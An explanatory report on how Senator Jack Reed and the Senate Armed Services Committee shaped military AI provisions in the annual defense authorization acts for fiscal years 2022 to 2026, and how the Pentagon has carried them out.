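# Jack Reed and military AI in the annual US defense acts

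## How can a committee leader shape military AI through the defense bill?

Jack Reed is a Democratic senator from Rhode Island and one of the two leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the yearly defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has legislated on artificial intelligence mostly through that law. According to Wikipedia's *Jack Reed (Rhode Island politician)*, he graduated from West Point and Harvard, served as an infantry officer in the 82nd Airborne Division from 1971 to 1979, and stayed in the reserves until 1991. He served six years in the House and has been in the Senate since 1997. In February 2021 he took over the committee from Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican. Air Force Times (2021) quoted a statement from his office promising a focus on "forward-looking policies, programs, platforms, and cyber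 defense systems". Since January 3, 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate, he has been the ranking member, the committee's senior member from the minority party.

Reed is about to change roles again after Democrats flipped nine Senate seats on November 3, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) names him as the next leader of the Senate committee and Adam Smith of Washington as the next chair of its House counterpart. *Veteran US Senator Returns To Washington* (2026), from the Rhode Island station Now 93.3, reports that Reed won his own race that day with about 67 percent of the vote. The remaining step is a formality under the party procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. A steering committee nominates each Democratic chair, and a majority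 of all Democratic senators must then approve the choice.

### From budget request to signature

An NDAA begins with the president's budget request, which is due in early February but often arrives late. The request for fiscal year 2026 arrived on May 2, 2025. The Pentagon usually sends Congress its own legislative proposals around the same time, and the two Armed Services Committees hold hearings on both. The chair has more power than the ranking member at this stage. The committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), let the chair call extra meetings and pick hearing witnesses after consulting the ranking member. The rules require only consultation, so the chair can proceed even if the ranking member objects. Subpoenas are harder to issue because a majority of the committee must authorize them.

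The chair's biggest advantage comes at the drafting stage. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024) explains that the chair decides which legislation the committee takes up and which text serves as the base for amendments. A clause in the base text stays unless a majority votes to remove it, but adding a new one requires both a sponsor and a majority.

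For the NDAA, though, the chair shares this power with other members. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes two stages of markup, in which members amend a draft and vote on it. Seven subcommittees go first, each working from a draft by its own chair. The full committee then combines their work with the "chair's mark", which covers matters outside the subcommittees' jurisdiction, including general defense policy, Pentagon organization and purchasing rules. An AI provision could plausibly start in the subcommittee on emerging threats, the one on cybersecurity, or the chair's mark if it creates an office or changes how the Pentagon buys software.

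A ranking member does most of his work before the markup begins. Staff from both parties settle as many amendments as they can in advance and bundle them into a managers' package, which the committee adopts by unanimous consent. Any senator on the committee can refuse that consent, and debate on an amendment has no time limit, so a chair who wants a quick markup has a reason to give the minority some of what it wants. The committee's votes suggest that this bargain held better for the FY2026 bill than for the FY2027 bill. With Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, as chair and Reed as ranking member, the committee approved the FY2026 bill by 26 to 1. A year later, it approved the FY2027 bill by 18 to 9.

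Outsiders see little of this because the full committee marks up the bill behind closed doors. In both 2025 and 2026, only the personnel subcommittee met in public.

On the Senate floor, a chair's main tool is the substitute amendment, which replaces the whole bill with a new version that includes the deals made since markup. Wicker offered one in September 2025, and the Senate passed the result on October 9 by 77 to 20, after considering dozens of floor amendments. But the Senate generally needs 60 votes to close debate, even on whether to take up a bill, so a united minority can block a bill on the floor, which it cannot do in committee. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that a motion to limit debate on taking up the FY2027 bill failed by 50 to 46 on July 14, 2026, and that the Senate had taken no further step ten days later. A ranking member cannot block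 a defense bill alone, but he is the person his party's senators are most likely to consult about whether to block it.

The House and Senate must then agree on a single text. Of the five acts for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, only the FY2024 act went through the conference committee described in textbooks, with members formally appointed from each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) notes that leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiated the other four themselves. In practice, the chair and ranking member of each committee make the final decisions, and their staffs do most of the drafting. A ranking member probably has the most influence at this stage, because the final text needs votes from both parties in the Senate. Negotiators can also weaken or drop a provision without a recorded vote. They released the FY2026 text on December 8, 2025. The House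 passed it two days later, 312 to 112, and the Senate passed it unchanged on December 17.

President Trump signed that act the next day. Neither committee leader has a formal part in the signing. Presidents have vetoed defense authorization bills in six cycles since FY1977, and Congress still enacted a law for the year each time.

### What the bill can make the Pentagon do

The NDAA authorizes spending, which means it gives permission to spend money but does not provide it. The FY2025 act authorized $883.7 billion, but the Pentagon could not spend any of it without a separate appropriations law, which different committees write. The permission still matters, because the Congressional Research Service calls the NDAA a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will later fund. However, Congress can create a new body without giving it resources. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026)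 criticize the FY2026 act for creating a committee on advanced AI without setting aside any staff or budget for it.

Only the text of the act is legally binding, but each committee also files a report with its bill, and the negotiators publish an explanatory statement with the final text. These documents explain what members meant. They also often contain "directive report language", which are instructions for the Pentagon to study a question or brief the committee by a certain date. Officials usually comply because the same committee will write next year's bill.

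How much a mandatory clause requires of the secretary of defense depends on its verb. If he "shall establish" a program, he has little choice about whether to have one, but if he "shall determine the advisability and feasibility" of a program, he only has to consider the idea and report back.

The AI provisions refer repeatedly to the CDAO and Directive 3000.09. CDAO stands for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or the officer who heads it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* says the office was created in 2021 to get stalled prototypes into use. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because Congress did not write the directive, the Pentagon can revise or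 waive it without a vote in either chamber, unless a statute says otherwise. A committee that wants a say over autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own once a person has activated them, therefore has to decide whether to legislate a limit or only require notice when the policy changes.

### Why AI provisions travel in this bill

The defense bill gives a committee leader influence over military AI most plainly because it passes reliably. The FY2026 act was the 65th in as many years. Few other policy bills have a comparable record, as lobbyists and senators know. In September 2024, with that Congress running out of time, Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* described the NDAA as one of the only vehicles left for passing policy legislation. The package included measures on AI, quantum technology and chipmaking equipment.

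A stand-alone bill has to win committee time, floor time and a House partner on its own merits. *Jack Reed*, a profile page from the American Institute of Physics, lists the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act among the senator's bills. The Act was introduced on December 19, 2024, and went no further. That Congress had only two weeks left, so the Act is weak evidence of what stand-alone bills can do, but it does show the kind of obstacle that the defense bill's yearly schedule removes.

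Senate procedure also lets the Armed Services Committee, in theory, legislate on matters that belong to other committees. The committee normally writes its NDAA from scratch and reports it as an "original bill", meaning one that nobody has formally introduced before. Senate rules bar a committee from reporting amendments with significant matter outside its jurisdiction, but the bar does not apply to an original bill, because its amendments are already part of the text when it reaches the floor. The check on this power is political, since senators whose committees were not consulted may withhold their votes.

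The defense bill covered a wide range of policy long before it dealt with AI. Basumallik and colleagues cite the Nunn-Lugar program, a major effort against nuclear proliferation that began as a proposed NDAA amendment, and the FY2019 act's ban on government use of equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 act, many meant to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI and others to govern it.

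Members vote on the defense bill as a whole. A senator who dislikes one AI clause is unlikely to oppose a bill of several hundred pages over it, which makes AI policy easy to pass this way. But a yes vote doesn't show support for any particular clause, so it is hard to tell afterwards who was behind the policy.

### Judging who deserves credit for a clause

The sponsor's name on the annual defense bill is a misleading guide to who shaped it. When a committee reports an original bill, Congress.gov lists the senator who reported it, usually the chair, as the sponsor. AIP therefore lists the Senate's NDAAs for fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025 as Reed's bills, in the same column as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Reed chose to put his name to the AI bill, but it is on the three defense bills because he chaired the committee.

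A chair sets the agenda, presides over the votes and helps negotiate the final text, so it is fair to hold him responsible for the bill as a whole, including the provisions he accepted and those he let drop. *Reed Announces Committee Leadership Assignments for 119th Congress*, from Reed's Senate office, says that Congress passed the FY2025 act "under Reed's leadership". That is a reasonable claim, but it is not evidence that he shaped any particular provision. The sponsor line also errs by understating his influence. Taken literally, it would imply that Reed had none after he lost the chair in January 2025, although he remained one of the few people negotiating the final text.

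Better evidence ties the senator to the clause itself:

- a bill that he sponsored, whose wording later turns up in the act
- an amendment filed under his name
- a speech, letter or hearing question about the specific provision, which counts for more if it came before the provision entered the bill

The committee's rules require its report to show how each member present voted on every roll call at markup, even in closed session. These records show where members stood on disputed amendments, but not who came up with the ideas.

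Many clauses have no record of which senator proposed them. A managers' package normally lists each amendment under its author's name, but a substitute merges everyone's proposals into one text without naming their authors. Some provisions start as legislative proposals that the Pentagon sends over with the budget, and reach the bill with no senator's name attached. When the record doesn't identify a senator, the committee should get the credit.

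One AI provision from Reed's last year as chair is known to have come from another senator, Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader. Bertuca (2024), in *Senate policy bill wants new DOD center of excellence for AI weapons*, reported that Schumer's amendment was in a package of 93 that the Senate's managers released in September 2024 for the FY2025 bill. It directed the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Weapon Systems Center of Excellence" to collect and share lessons about such weapons from across the department. Its inclusion in the package signaled some support, but it had no separate floor vote. Axios reported that senators did not plan to debate their version of the bill and meant to use the amendments in bargaining with the House.

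When negotiators released their version of the bill in December 2024, DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers set to punt AI weapon systems center decision to Pentagon* (2024) reported that the order to create a center had become an order to consider one. Section 1534 of the enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2024), keeps a full list of things a center might do, such as working with Ukraine on best practices and safety guidelines. But it requires the secretary of defense only to judge whether one or more centers would be advisable and feasible, to report within 180 days, and to include a plan if the answer is yes. President Biden signed the act on December 23, 2024, so the report was due in June 2025, five months into the next administration.

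Reed is listed as the sponsor of the Senate's FY2025 defense bill, but Schumer proposed the center. Negotiators for the two Armed Services Committees softened the wording. Reed was one of them, as chair of the Senate committee, but DefenseScoop did not report which of them had asked for the change.

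## What did the acts passed under Reed's chairmanship require on AI?

Most of the AI provisions that Congress passed while Reed was chair, in the acts for fiscal years 2022 to 2025, required the Pentagon to plan, study or report. For example, one required it to consider creating a weapons center. The main exception concerns the CDAO, which the Pentagon had set up on its own authority. Congress then gave the office purchasing powers, a legal right to the whole department's data and a council to lead.

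### FY2022: reviews, and a pilot the Pentagon could decline

NGAUS's *FY22 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a summary from the National Guard's association, records that the House passed the final FY2022 bill on December 7, 2021, and the Senate on December 15. President Biden signed it on December 27. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) lists 14 provisions related to AI, some only loosely, such as those on circuit boards and a Navy community college.

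*FY2022 NDAA, Section 226*, reprinted in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the broadest order. It gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until late June 2022, to review where the department could use AI and to set performance objectives with metrics. Each military department had to identify its gaps in software, data science and AI skills and set targets for hiring and training. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to assess the use of AI in war games, and the comptroller its use in office work such as personnel, auditing and real estate. A report to Congress was due 120 days after the review. Congress left the choice of targets to the Pentagon, which could therefore comply by setting easy ones.

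Congress was more cautious about sharing data. Companies that build military AI need military data to train it but often can't get that data. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 232*, the defense secretary "may" run a pilot program that opens selected Pentagon data sets to companies and public bodies. The section required him only to brief Congress within 270 days on whether he intended to run the program and, if not, why. Potomac Officers Club's *Bipartisan AI Advancement Legislation Enacted Together With FY 2022 NDAA* traces the pilot to a bill by Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat.

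The act also required the Pentagon to respond to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel created by Congress that had just published its final report. For each recommendation about the department, the secretary had to either provide a plan to carry it out or explain why he refused. According to Stanford HAI, he had to give Congress at least one report and one briefing in each of fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The commission's ideas reached the bill partly through the House. In an announcement carried by Vote Smart, Jim Langevin, another Rhode Island Democrat, said the House committee had adopted 11 AI amendments based on the panel's work. He had offered them with Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican.

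One FY2022 provision required the Pentagon to start courses on emerging technologies for senior leaders within two years. It also required the Pentagon to make them mandatory for every general, admiral and senior civilian executive within five years, by the end of 2026.

### How the Pentagon created the CDAO

Several of these clauses assigned work to the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office that the Pentagon was already replacing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the department set up the JAIC in 2018 under its chief information officer to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. On December 8, 2021, the day after the House passed the FY2022 bill, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed a memo ordering the creation of the CDAO, which would succeed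 the JAIC and report directly to her. Further memos in February 2022 made the new office responsible for data and AI strategy, shared digital infrastructure, and spreading tools that had proved useful.

Martell (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, written for a House hearing while he headed the office, lists the four organizations it brought together:

- the JAIC
- the Chief Data Officer
- the Defense Digital Service
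- the office behind Advana, the department's data analytics platform

A departmental order created the CDAO, relying on section 238 of the FY2019 act, which requires the secretary to designate a senior official for AI. Hicks's memo cited that section, but the Pentagon itself chose the office and its direct line to the deputy secretary. A later deputy secretary could therefore change the reporting line by memo, as one did in August 2025. Congress did not fix the CDAO's reporting line in law, although in the FY2024 act it required the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to report directly to the secretary.

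### FY2023: an option becomes an order

The FY2023 act became law on December 23, 2022. Much of its AI text updates existing law to reflect the reorganization. ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) shows that the JAIC's duties passed to "the official designated" under the FY2019 act, in practice the CDAO. The JAIC's special authorities for hiring experts and buying technology passed to the same official.

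Besides changing names, section 212 made two substantive edits. Hicks's memo had left the Chief Data Officer formally reporting through the chief information officer because a clause in the FY2020 act required it. Section 212 deleted that clause, which removed a legal obstacle to a full merger. It also made the previous year's data-sharing pilot mandatory by changing "may" to "shall", deleting the word "pilot", and removing the secretary's option to decline and explain why. He now had to set up the repositories and brief Congress on progress by July 1, 2023. Of the changes in the four acts, this is the clearest case of Congress making something optional a requirement.

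The Senate Armed Services Committee, which Reed chaired, listed a provision to clarify the CDAO's role in its report on its own draft that year. The House version also had a section on the role, with the same title as section 212 of the law, according to the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor. At least the title, then, seems to have come from the House.

The act's main new assignment concerned cyber operations. ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022) required the head of US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer to write, within 270 days (by September 2023), a five-year plan for "rapidly adopting and acquiring" AI for the military's cyber forces. The plan had to cover AI for attacking and defending networks, and ways to protect the military's own AI systems from attack. It also had to include a schedule with milestones, cost estimates and an assessment of how adversaries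 might use AI over the next five years. This assignment was more specific than the FY2022 review, since Congress could later compare the milestones with what happened. The required briefing was classified, so the public could not make that comparison.

ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1513* (2022) is wider in scope. It required the deputy secretary to choose priority projects in data and AI, assign people and funding to them, and hold the military departments and commands accountable for sharing their data. The CDAO had to produce a plan to speed up the security approvals that new software needs before operational use. Congress asked for yearly briefings until the end of 2025.

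In comments to DefenseScoop posted by CNAS, the think tank where she then worked, former Pentagon official Alexandra Seymour said earlier acts had focused more on ethics, the workforce and organization, while this one concentrated on faster adoption. The cyber plan fits her description well. So do the data repositories and the priority projects, which were both meant to remove things that slowed AI projects.

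The 2023 act required more disclosure from civilian agencies than from the military. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022) describes a rule requiring federal agencies other than the Pentagon to keep inventories of how they use AI and publish them where law and policy allow.

### FY2024: powers for the CDAO and the first safety checks

The FY2024 act has the most AI governance of the four. The final votes were 310 to 118 in the House and 87 to 13 in the Senate, according to *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA* (2023) by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that welcomed the AI provisions. The act became law on December 22, 2023.

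The FY2023 act told the deputy secretary to make military departments and commands share their data. ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023) goes further in section 1521, which says the CDAO "may access and control" any data those organizations collect or use, on the secretary's behalf. In the FY2022 pilot, "may" left the Pentagon free to do nothing, but in section 1521 it gives the CDAO a legal basis for demanding data that a general or agency head refuses to hand over.

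Section 1521 also created the CDAO Governing Council, which the CDAO heads. Its members include four under secretaries, the chief information officer and the top purchasing officials of the military departments. The council must meet at least twice a year. It issues guidance on ethics and bias, reviews AI spending to the extent its head considers necessary, and reports to Congress at least every 18 months. LegiScan's *US SB3004* (2023) shows that Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced a separate bill on the data power and the council in October 2023. The Senate had already passed its defense bill in July, so their bill may have repeated text from it.

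Congress extended the CDAO's purchasing authority but seemed unhappy with how little the Pentagon had done with it. Section 1541, in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), moved the expiry date from October 2025 to October 2029. It also required a plan within 30 days for using the authority, and a demonstration within 90 days of something bought with it.

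Section 1544 set the Pentagon 14 tasks, all due within 120 days, by April 20, 2024. They included:

- a strategic plan for generative AI, including a policy on its use
- a plan to put commercial language models on classified networks
- a plan to protect the department's models and data from theft and tampering
- guidance on measuring whether AI programs were working

Another task dealt with human oversight when AI helps generate lethal options. The four-month deadline is short for 14 department-wide documents, and the section includes no penalty for missing it.

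Apart from the rules on autonomous weapons, the second half of section 1544 is the closest thing to a safety rule in the four acts. The secretary, acting through the CDAO, must have a process for checking whether an AI technology meets a testing framework based on the department's principles for responsible AI. If a technology fails, the department must report the problem and fix it. If the fix doesn't work, the department must stop using the technology until one does. Few AI provisions from these years order the Pentagon to stop doing anything. But the rule's strictness depends on the CDAO, which Congress was also pressing to field AI faster. The CDAO picks the framework, and the section gives no outside body a role in checking the results.

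Two other provisions concern weaknesses in military AI. Section 1542 gave the CDAO 180 days to develop a bug bounty program, which would pay outsiders to find flaws in the large generative models that the department was adopting. The CDAO "may" carry out the program, but a closing clause confirms that nothing in the section requires it. Section 1545, passed in 2023 before AI agents were in wide use, ordered a one-year study of the vulnerabilities of military AI, including how several AI systems might interact and what happens as systems act more independently.

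Both ideas got into the Senate bill without needing Reed's committee. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI 'Group of Four' amendments package in Senate NDAA* reports that they came in a package of four AI amendments that the Senate added in July 2023. Section 1543, which created a prize competition for technology that detects or labels AI-generated content, also came from the Senate. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found the competition in the Senate's bill but not the House's. The Pentagon had 270 days to set it up, and the competition's legal authority expired at the end of 2025.

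### FY2025: workforce, computing power and a pilot for shipyards

Reed's last bill as chair passed the committee 22 to 3 and the Senate 85 to 14. Nearly everything it ordered was due under the Trump administration, as was the report on weapons centers.

The act's largest AI requirement concerns computing. Section 1532, in AGORA's copy of the act, requires the secretary to expand the department's high-performance computing and set aside part of the new capacity for the specialized chips that train and run large AI systems. The department must use the expanded computing to develop general-purpose military AI that can handle text, audio and images, and must avoid, as far as practical, duplicating products it could buy. It must also write a roadmap of its future computing needs. Section 1532 sets no deadline for any of this and authorizes no specific sum. Section 1533, which is narrower, gave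 the CDAO 180 days to plan how AI programs should budget for the data they need, a cost that program offices can easily leave out when they budget only for software.

ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 221* shows that earlier orders on AI staffing had guaranteed little progress. In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to find its gaps in AI skills, but three years later Congress was asking which jobs counted as AI jobs. Section 221 required the secretary of defense to appoint a civilian Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer by April 30, 2025, to define the AI workforce and mark its jobs in personnel records. A briefing on which positions belonged to that workforce was due that August.

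ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225* requires the Governing Council to identify AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary obtained them, and to develop strategies to keep powerful models out of adversaries' hands. The wording is broad enough to cover models owned by private companies. The council cannot impose requirements on those companies, but it can recommend new laws to Congress.

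Section 237 began as a provision in the committee's draft and shows how negotiators can loosen an order without removing it. It tells the secretary to test whether AI software can make the Pentagon's depots, shipyards, factories and contract offices work more efficiently. The pilot had to begin within 60 days, and a report with measured results at each site was due a year after it started. The Congressional Research Service (2025) dates the committee's report on its bill to July 8, 2024. Sixteen days later, Rounds introduced nearly the same pilot as a separate bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 4758* (2024). The three versions differ in a few places:

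| | Committee draft | Rounds's bill | Enacted section 237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | None | $35 million | None |
| Can an existing program count as the pilot? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes |
| Contract work covered | Includes reviews of contracts managed by the Defense Contract Management Agency | Same as draft | Includes contract reviews and the agency's Modernization and Analytics Initiative |
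| Data the software must connect to | "Relevant" sources | "Relevant" sources | "Authoritative" sources |

The second row matters most. The committee's text, which U.S. Congress published with the reported bill, most naturally meant that the Pentagon would start something new. The law in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 237* lets it give the name to a project it already has. That may be sensible if a good project exists, but it also lets the department comply without changing much. The $35 million minimum, which appears only in Rounds's bill, would have made this harder.

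The committee's draft and Rounds's bill both say that the secretary shall "be implemented" according to human-centered design, a grammatical mistake that the final law corrects. The shared mistake means that one was almost certainly copied from the other, or both from the same original. The committee's version was public first, so Rounds's bill doesn't prove that the idea was his. But he sat on the committee and could have proposed the clause there before introducing his own bill.

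The Senate Armed Services Committee used the same sentence to describe the pilot in the highlights of its draft and in its summary of the final act, so the two summaries do not show any change between the draft and the act.

Reed didn't mention AI in his comments when the Senate passed the bill on December 18, 2024. His statement, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed, Wicker Praise Senate Passage* (2024), covers competition with China, alliances in the Pacific, ships, aircraft, drones and missile defenses. He emphasized a pay raise for servicemembers and better housing and health care for their families most. Wicker, then the ranking member, didn't mention AI either. The omission suggests that Reed didn't regard the AI provisions as a main selling point of his last bill as chair. It doesn't show that he was uninterested in AI, because a short statement on a bill this size leaves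 out a great deal.

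## What did the FY2026 act add, and has the Pentagon carried it out?

Reed was in the minority when Congress wrote the FY2026 act, but the bill passed with votes from both parties. After the 26 to 1 committee vote, the Senate approved the final text 77 to 20 in December 2025. Most of its AI provisions, like those from Reed's years as chair, order the Pentagon to form a group, write a policy or brief Congress. Two more ambitious provisions require the department to assess its most widely used AI systems against a common standard and to plan for AI far more capable than anything it has now.

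### A common test for AI models

The FY2024 act required the Pentagon to check its AI against a testing framework and stop using whatever failed, but it let the CDAO pick the framework. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) lists what a framework must contain. A team led by the CDAO must write standards for performance, testing, security, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. It must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department might buy, and decide how demanding an assessment should be for a given use.

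Congress set no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues find that understandable, since standards fixed in law go out of date, but they criticize section 1533 for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined. The section also has no rule for what happens when a system does badly, which is a bigger gap. The FY2024 order to stop using failed systems could fill that gap, but only if the CDAO adopts the new framework for that purpose too.

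The Pentagon has to assess only "major" AI systems, which must meet three conditions:

- The system is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm.
- It has at least 500 users in the department each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, such as personnel and administration.

The third condition excludes almost nothing, so coverage depends on the first two. The 500-user threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a program that 300 analysts use to pick targets would be exempt from the required assessment, while a widely used office tool could need one. Basumallik and colleagues similarly warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The definition also leaves out systems that the department uses only for research or testing.

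The timetable is slow, with the framework due on June 1, 2027, and the assessments due by January 1, 2028. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's use of AI has grown quickly. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models. At a May 2026 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000 before the platform existed. If GenAI.mil counts as a major system, staff could be using it for two years before the Pentagon has to finish assessing it under section 1533.

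Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each of four steps, from setting up the team to finishing the assessments, but missing a deadline doesn't trigger a briefing. The section also doesn't hold back any money, a stronger method that Congress used elsewhere in the same act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1509, which limits spending on a project to connect the military's command networks until the secretary of defense provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress.

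### Planning for advanced AI

Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast where AI is heading, including the possible development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and study how rivals might use such systems. It must also write a policy for adopting and governing advanced AI, with safeguards to preserve appropriate human decision-making.

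The act doesn't define AGI, which usually means AI that could do most of the thinking that people do at work. An earlier version of the bill defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Without a definition in the act, the steering committee can choose its own, and a demanding one would make AGI look more distant and the planning less urgent.

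The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. They also worry that its busy leaders will hand the work to subordinates who lack the authority to settle difficult questions. But they say the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. The committee will stay open for 11 months after the report is due, but the act doesn't require it to produce anything else in that time.

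Section 1534 is more about adoption. It requires the CDAO to set up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where people can try out AI without affecting systems the military depends on. Congress wanted both beginners and experts to have access, which should help staff learn what the tools can and can't do. However, the section gives little guidance on how a successful experiment would move into regular use.

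### Security rules and the DeepSeek ban

Two sections deal with attacks on military AI. Section 1512 requires a department-wide security policy for AI that covers counterfeit parts, unauthorized access, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (deliberately corrupting the material a model learns from). Section 1513 extends security requirements to companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon. The department must write a framework with industry and academia, then put it into effect through its purchasing rules or something similar. It must weigh the security benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI down. Officials who care mostly about speed could use that instruction to justify weak requirements.

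Section 1532 is the only one of the main AI sections that bans anything. It bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or from companies linked to High Flyer, which funds DeepSeek. The secretary can grant waivers case by case, such as for research or counterterrorism. The Congressional Research Service describes the ban as also covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Kraus writes that the secretary only has to consider guidance restricting other companies from adversary countries.

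The FY2023 act required a five-year plan for AI in cyber operations. Section 1542 of the FY2026 act now requires yearly reviews of Cyber Command's budget to examine whether AI spending matches that plan's milestones. Few AI provisions from these years require a check on an earlier one.

### A strategy that put speed first

On January 9, 2026, 22 days after the act became law, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with different priorities. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. According to Kraus, Hegseth told officials in the strategy to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and he set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target whatever slowed AI down.

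The strategy doesn't openly contradict the act and couldn't override it. Kraus thinks the two agree on cybersecurity, because Hegseth included secure use in his definition of responsible AI. The conflict is over matters Congress left to the department's judgment. A team can write the framework that section 1533 requires and still make the tests easy to pass, and Kraus expects the result may be less focused on safety than the law's wording suggests.

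Hegseth also told AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their products. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and later built a program around them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the new strategy redefined responsible AI as using models free from vendor policies that might limit lawful military uses. Michael testified in May that seven companies had agreed to such terms. Anthropic refused, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

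A reasonable argument for these terms is that a military can't easily plan around a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. But vendors' policies were also an outside limit on what the Pentagon did with AI. Removing them makes the Pentagon rely more on its own checks, and the framework in section 1533 isn't due until June 2027.

### The CDAO under new management

The act gives the most work to the CDAO, which had recently been demoted within the Pentagon. The office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under Michael. Four months later, Congress put the CDAO in charge of the assessment team, so it is supposed to lead a group that includes a representative of its boss's office.

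Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts feared the move would sideline the Pentagon's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said it had instead helped the office work faster. The growth of GenAI.mil supports him as far as adoption goes, but it is little evidence of whether the office can still tell a general or another under secretary that a system isn't ready, which the assessment work might require. The CDAO's account of its approach begins with speed and promises "calculated risks".

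### Which deadlines has the Pentagon met?

The main dates in the act are:

| Due date | Section | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | 1534 | Set up the sandbox task force |
| April 1, 2026 | 1535 | Set up the steering committee on advanced AI |
| June 1, 2026 | 1533 | Set up the assessment team |
| June 16, 2026 | 1513 | Update Congress on security rules for contractors |
| August 1, 2026 | 1534 | Brief Congress on the task force's goals |
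| January 1, 2027 | 1533 | Choose organizations to lead on AI in each functional area |
| January 31, 2027 | 1535 | Send Congress the report on advanced AI |
| June 1, 2027 | 1533 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | 1533 | Finish assessing major AI systems |

The first five deadlines have passed, and there seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met any of them. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the steering committee existed. It may exist anyway, since the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it, and officials may have briefed Congress in private. The "sandboxes" that GAO mentions at the CDAO are joint reviews that look for gaps in AI policy, so they don't show that the department has complied with section 1534.

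The report on advanced AI will be a better test because it must cover specific subjects by a fixed date. Reed will probably be chair again when it is due, which would give him more power to call a hearing if the report is late or lacks detail.

### What the auditors found

GAO's audit is the best public evidence of how much capacity the CDAO has for this kind of work, though it doesn't establish whether the Pentagon met these deadlines. In its 2024 report on the FY2025 bill, Reed's committee, which he then chaired, asked GAO to review how the Pentagon was carrying out its guidance on responsible AI. GAO published the results on October 14, 2026.

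*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

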